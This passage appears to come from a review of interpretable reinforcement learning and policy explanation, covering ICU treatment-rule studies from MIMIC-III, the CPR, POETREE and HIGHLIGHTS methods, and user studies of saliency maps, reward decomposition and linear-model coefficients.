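Region size resembles Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's local mass, the probability that a new case falls in the region, but STACHE counts every state equally, including states the agent may never reach. A large region could therefore cover very few of the situations that occur. The result also depends on how the analyst divides the state into variables. A complete list of 125 states is also too long to remember without a short description.

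An analyst could run a similar search on CPR by changing one past measurement or prescription at a time and recording how far the history can change before the predicted decision changes. If the region for a typical patient contained most histories with antibiotics prescribed yesterday, one explanation would cover those histories. The analyst would first have to divide the measurements into discrete steps, and the search would probably have to stop early because there are 21 past measurements by day four.

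Researchers can also interfere with an agent while it acts. In *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025) added a small random shift to each action and recorded the effect on the total reward. They learned a single summary of the states and actions from many such runs, choosing the one that best explains why some runs go better than others. They applied the method to a pendulum and a table tennis robot. Researchers can't randomly shift the drug doses of intensive-care patients, so they usually rely on existing records.

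### Treatment rules for low blood pressure

*An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used reinforcement learning to derive readable treatment rules from hospital records. Doctors can give patients with hypotension, or low blood pressure, fluids, vasopressors, both or neither. The data came from 15,653 intensive-care stays in MIMIC-III, with 123 variables for each hour.

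Zhang and colleagues looked for groups of similar patients whom doctors had treated differently. They included only patients with a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg, and required more than ten patients for each of at least two treatments. This reduced 102,844 time points to 19 decision regions. The learned policy chooses a treatment only in these regions and follows usual practice everywhere else. Because there are so few regions, the whole policy fits in one figure, and a simple algorithm can find the best treatment for each region once success is defined.

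The researchers tried three definitions of success, based on survival, blood pressure and predicted risk of death. On held-out patients, the learned policies scored between −0.48 and −0.30 under importance sampling, compared with −0.67 for current practice (higher is better). The effective sample size was 705 to 785, compared with 1,000 for current practice, so the estimates use much of the data. But Zhang and colleagues stress that these estimates can't show that a policy is effective or even safe.

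Reading the rules revealed some doubtful recommendations. In one region, the policy recommended vasopressors and more fluid for patients who had already received a lot of fluid and needed extra oxygen. Doctors may have limited fluid for these patients to keep it out of their lungs. In the two regions with the most severe hypotension, two of the three policies recommended no treatment. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these patients were likely to do badly whatever doctors did. Alternatively, doctors may have tended to treat patients who seemed sicker than their records showed, which would make treatment look less useful than it was.

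The policy is only partly transparent, because a patient's region depends on a similarity measure that the researchers fitted to doctors' judgements. A doctor can more easily check what the policy recommends for region 6 than why a particular patient belongs there.

#### Doing well and describing what others do

CPR and the hypotension policy both come from MIMIC-III, but CPR succeeds if it predicts what doctors did, whereas the hypotension policy is meant to depart from that wherever another treatment seems better. Its recommendation of extra fluid for patients in region 6 is therefore not evidence that doctors favour giving those patients more fluid.

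A linear policy with a high return shows that a linear rule can do the task, but other policies may do it equally well in different ways. According to Xie and colleagues, some of the linear policies from 2018 walked with rapid, unrealistic leg movements. Their coefficients would be a poor description of how people or animals walk, however high the return.

Distillation is closer to what Deuschel and colleagues did, because it fits a simple policy to decisions made by someone or something else. A researcher can also let the simple policy act and see where it goes wrong, which hospital records don't allow. The linear policies for the navigation task, for example, went wrong around the pit.

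## Studies of what people understand from each kind of explanation

A description can match a policy exactly but do very little to help a reader understand it. Nobody could foresee a simulated humanoid's backflip by reading a matrix of 1,568 coefficients, even though the matrix gives the exact effect of every joint angle and speed. Researchers have measured understanding by asking people which explanation they prefer, having them predict what a model will do, having them pick the better of two agents, or checking whether they notice a model's mistakes. An explanation that does well on one of these measures can do badly on another.

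### What clinicians say they understand

Pace and colleagues asked five practising UK clinicians to score, out of ten, how well they could understand the decision-making process in four models. The table shows the average scores beside the AUROCs from the same paper.

| Model | Clinicians' score | AUROC, MRI scans | AUROC, antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree without history | 9.3 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
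| POETREE | 8.3 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| INTERPOLE | 7.3 | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| Recurrent network | 0.3 | 0.59 | 0.67 |

The clinicians gave the highest clarity score to the tree that ignores the patient's history, but that tree predicted antibiotic decisions no better than guessing. A clinician could understand it completely and learn almost nothing about how doctors prescribe antibiotics. However, POETREE came second for clarity and had the highest AUROC on both tasks, so the scores don't show a strict trade-off between clarity and accuracy.

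The recurrent network's score of 0.3 depends heavily on how Pace and colleagues presented the network. They showed clinicians a table in which eight unlabelled numbers summarised the history at each visit. They had also calculated how much each measurement contributed to the network's predictions, and a chart of those contributions would probably have scored higher. CPR's encoder produces hidden numbers of the same kind, but readers see the coefficients instead, so we can't infer CPR's score from the network's.

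The survey is also very small, as Pace and colleagues acknowledge. Five whole-number scores can't average 9.3, so either some clinicians gave fractional scores or not all of them scored every model. The clinicians didn't know which method the researchers had developed, which reduces one source of bias.

The clinicians' comments are more informative than the scores. They said the tree's flow chart was closest to how they work, which is by ruling out diagnoses and treatments step by step. They were less sure how to interpret POETREE's history vector. They also objected to INTERPOLE's triangle of beliefs because patients fall on a continuum of severity, and because it doesn't show the usual progression from normal functioning through mild impairment to dementia.

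Hüyük and colleagues had earlier consulted nine clinicians in the United States, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and China. They showed the clinicians one patient's history in three forms: the latest visit only, a table of all visits, and the path of the doctor's beliefs through the triangle. All nine preferred the triangle. Seven of the nine preferred decision boundaries in the triangle to a reward function, which assigns a value to each outcome.

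Each question stated a hypothesis and asked which picture expressed it most readily. One clinician chose the triangle as best expressing the hypothesis that the MRI scan had revealed the patient's impairment, but added that the hypothesis was false. The clinician thought the dementia score had already shown the impairment, and that a slight worsening in that score had probably prompted the scan. Another clinician called the triangle the clearest of the three pictures and the one with the least actual data. Clinicians can therefore prefer an explanation that they think is wrong or incomplete.

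Neither survey had clinicians predict a decision or look for an error. Deuschel and colleagues report no user study of CPR, so their paper has no comparable evidence that clinicians understand or even like its coefficients.

### Judging agents from a few moments

Studies of game-playing agents have tested understanding more directly, because the researchers know how good each agent is and what it was trained to do. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, summarise an agent with a few short video clips of important moments. Their algorithm measures the importance of a state s by

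I(s) = (value of the best action in s) − (value of the worst action in s)

where an action's value is its expected return. When a self-driving car can take either of two turns and arrive at about the same time, the choice matters little. Missing a motorway exit costs much more. The algorithm keeps the five most important moments from 50 games and adds the steps just before and after each one.

A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, avoids near-duplicates. It compares each new moment with the most similar one already in the summary and replaces that one only if the new moment is more important.

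Amir and Amir trained three agents on a version of Pacman, for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. Participants watched summaries of two agents at a time and chose one to play on their behalf, with a small bonus for picking the better player. In the first experiment, with 40 people, the odds of a correct choice were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with randomly chosen clips, and 12 times as high as with clips from the start of the game. If people were right half of the time with random clips, they would be right about 70% of the time with HIGHLIGHTS.

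The best agent took more risks early on, so clips from the start of the game misled some participants into expecting it to die soon. In a second experiment, with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV helped participants tell the two weakest agents apart better than basic HIGHLIGHTS did. Participants in that experiment also chose more accurately with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but they were no more confident.

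Amir and Amir call such a summary global because it shows the agent in a range of situations. "Global explanation" can also mean a rule that covers every case, but a viewer of this summary has to work out a rule from five examples.

#### Adding saliency maps

A clip shows what the agent did but not why. A saliency map can add a reason. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it as a heat map laid over the agent's view to mark the pixels that mattered most for its decision. This is a local explanation, since every moment has its own map. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) points out that researchers often use such maps to explain agents, although it is unclear whether the explanations are useful.

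Huber, Weitz and colleagues, in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, tested global and local explanations on 133 people. The researchers trained one Pacman agent on the normal score, another only to eat power pills, and a third with a large penalty for being caught by ghosts. Participants saw either important moments of each agent's play or randomly sampled ones, with or without saliency maps. They then described each agent's strategy, picked the objects that mattered most to its decisions, and chose the better agent from each pair.

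People who saw clips of important moments were better at picking the objects than people who saw random clips. Among people who weren't shown saliency maps, they were also better at choosing the stronger agent. The maps had no statistically significant effect on either task, though there were hints that they helped people describe strategies when the clips showed important moments and compare agents when the clips were random. Most participants did not mention the maps when they explained their answers, and some disliked them. One wasn't sure whether it was better for an agent to attend to the whole board or a small area.

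This result doesn't count strongly against CPR, because a saliency map, unlike a logistic coefficient, doesn't show the direction or size of an effect.

#### Adding reward decomposition

Reward decomposition is closer to CPR because it is part of the model from the start. The agent learns a separate value for each kind of reward and chooses the action with the highest total. Suppose a driving agent expects 9 points for speed and 3 for lane changes if it accelerates, and 4 and 6 if it changes lanes. It accelerates because 12 is more than 10, and a bar chart of the separate values shows that the speed reward accounts for the choice.

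Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested these charts in a motorway simulation with 127 participants and in Pacman with 159. As in the saliency study, participants saw either important or randomly sampled moments, with or without the local explanation. They then judged which of two rewards each agent prioritized.

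The charts clearly improved people's answers in both environments. Choosing important moments helped only in Pacman, and only for people who had no charts. Combining the two was no better overall than charts alone, but it may have helped when an agent's priorities were similar, as with a driving agent that got 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, or a Pacman agent that only slightly preferred blue ghosts to ordinary pills. The table gives the average share of correct answers for these two agents.

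| What participants saw | Driving agent | Pacman agent |
|---|---|---|
| Random moments | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Important moments | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Random moments with charts | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Important moments with charts | 0.55 | 0.31 |

For the driving agent, the 95% confidence intervals for the last two rows overlap widely, so the difference may be due to chance. For the Pacman agent, the charts added almost nothing once people saw important moments.

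Septon and colleagues suggest that the charts may have suited the task too well, since the question was about the agent's priorities, which the charts display. The comparison also varied more than the presence of charts, because people with charts saw still images and people without them saw videos.

The study is still good evidence that a few local explanations can answer a general question. Participants saw only five or eight moments per agent but could often infer its overall priorities, because those priorities stay the same from one moment to the next. Similarly, a reader could learn a hospital's habits from a few of CPR's coefficient sets if the sets hardly varied, but then one global set would work as well.

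### Predicting a linear model and catching its mistakes

The most relevant evidence on coefficients comes from four experiments with 3,800 people in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018). In the first, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York City apartments, most of them with help from a linear regression model. Some had a model with two features, number of bathrooms and floor area, and others had one with eight. Within each group, half saw the model's coefficients and half saw only its predictions. The researchers chose apartments so that the two models' rounded predictions agreed on nearly all of them, so only the presentation differed.

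For each apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. People who saw the two-feature model's coefficients guessed its predictions most accurately. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight coefficients guessed least accurately, behind even those who saw no coefficients.

Seeing a simple model's coefficients did not make people follow its advice more closely, although most would have done better to copy its predictions than to adjust them. In three of the four experiments, it also made them worse at correcting a serious mistake. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the coefficients corrected this price less than those who saw only the prediction, even though the bathroom coefficient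 showed the cause of the error.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect information overload, meaning that people were too busy with the numbers to notice the odd layout. Two results support this. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who could see its coefficients then corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, visible coefficients did almost no harm to participants who saw a note that the apartment was unusual.

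CPR's antibiotics model, with eight numbers per patient-day, resembles the eight-feature model more than the two-feature one. It may be harder to use, because its coefficients change with the patient's history, whereas the apartment model's coefficients stayed the same and participants could practise on ten examples. But the participants were members of the public, and a doctor who knows what creatinine means may cope better with eight numbers. A stronger lasso penalty could reduce the list to two or three measurements, though it would probably make the model less accurate. A hospital could also copy the two remedies by asking doctors to record their own decision first and flagging patients unlike those in the training data.

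### Reading thousands of local models

A researcher who wants to see how a whole hospital prescribes first has to summarise CPR's roughly 25,000 sets of coefficients. Huber and colleagues point out that studies of local explanations usually involve an unstated global choice, because someone has to decide which cases to show. In their own study, the choice of cases mattered more than the local explanations.

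One option is to group the coefficient sets, as Deuschel and colleagues did with their two-dimensional map. The three clusters they found are a global explanation much shorter than the model itself. But the clusters depend on the analyst's decisions as well as the doctors'. The intercept differs most between the clusters, so a map that left it out might group patients by the weight given to temperature or creatinine instead of by yesterday's prescription. The choice of units also matters, since a coefficient per degree of temperature is larger than one per tenth of a degree.

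Rajapakse and colleagues made similar choices when they summarised the behaviour of simulated robots. They cut each run into overlapping segments of 20 steps, used a neural network to turn each segment into a list of numbers, and sorted the lists into clusters. They chose the number of clusters using a statistical measure of how well the clusters separate. Segments of 10 steps or a different network could have produced other "behaviours" from the same robot. To check that a cluster mattered, they removed it from the training data, trained a new policy and measured how the rewards changed.

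Even in a sensible cluster, the average can hide the patients for whom a variable matters most. Suppose that 100 patients were on antibiotics yesterday. For 90 of them the coefficient on creatinine is −0.2, and for the other 10 it is −2. The average is −0.38, so one extra standard deviation of creatinine appears to cut the odds of another dose by about a third. The true reduction is 18% for the 90 patients and 86% for the other 10.

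Another option is to show a few real cases, as HIGHLIGHTS does. *Summarizing agent strategies*, a later paper on the same approach, argues that this saves people the work of specifying many queries. However, HIGHLIGHTS needs the value of each action, which hospital records don't contain, so an analyst would need another way to pick cases. Random patient-days would mostly show doctors repeating the previous day's decision. Days on which treatment changed would be more informative, but a reader who saw only those would think doctors change treatment far more often than they do. Amir and Amir warn of the same problem and suggest that a summary should also convey how common each situation is.

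An experiment could measure what readers gain from the individual coefficients. Researchers could give one group of clinicians CPR's coefficients for each patient, a second group only the average coefficients of the three clusters, and a third group POETREE's tree. All three groups would predict what the hospital's doctors did next for new patients, including some for whom the models are badly wrong. If the second group did as well as the first, readers could use the three average sets of coefficients for this task instead of the 25,000 individual sets.
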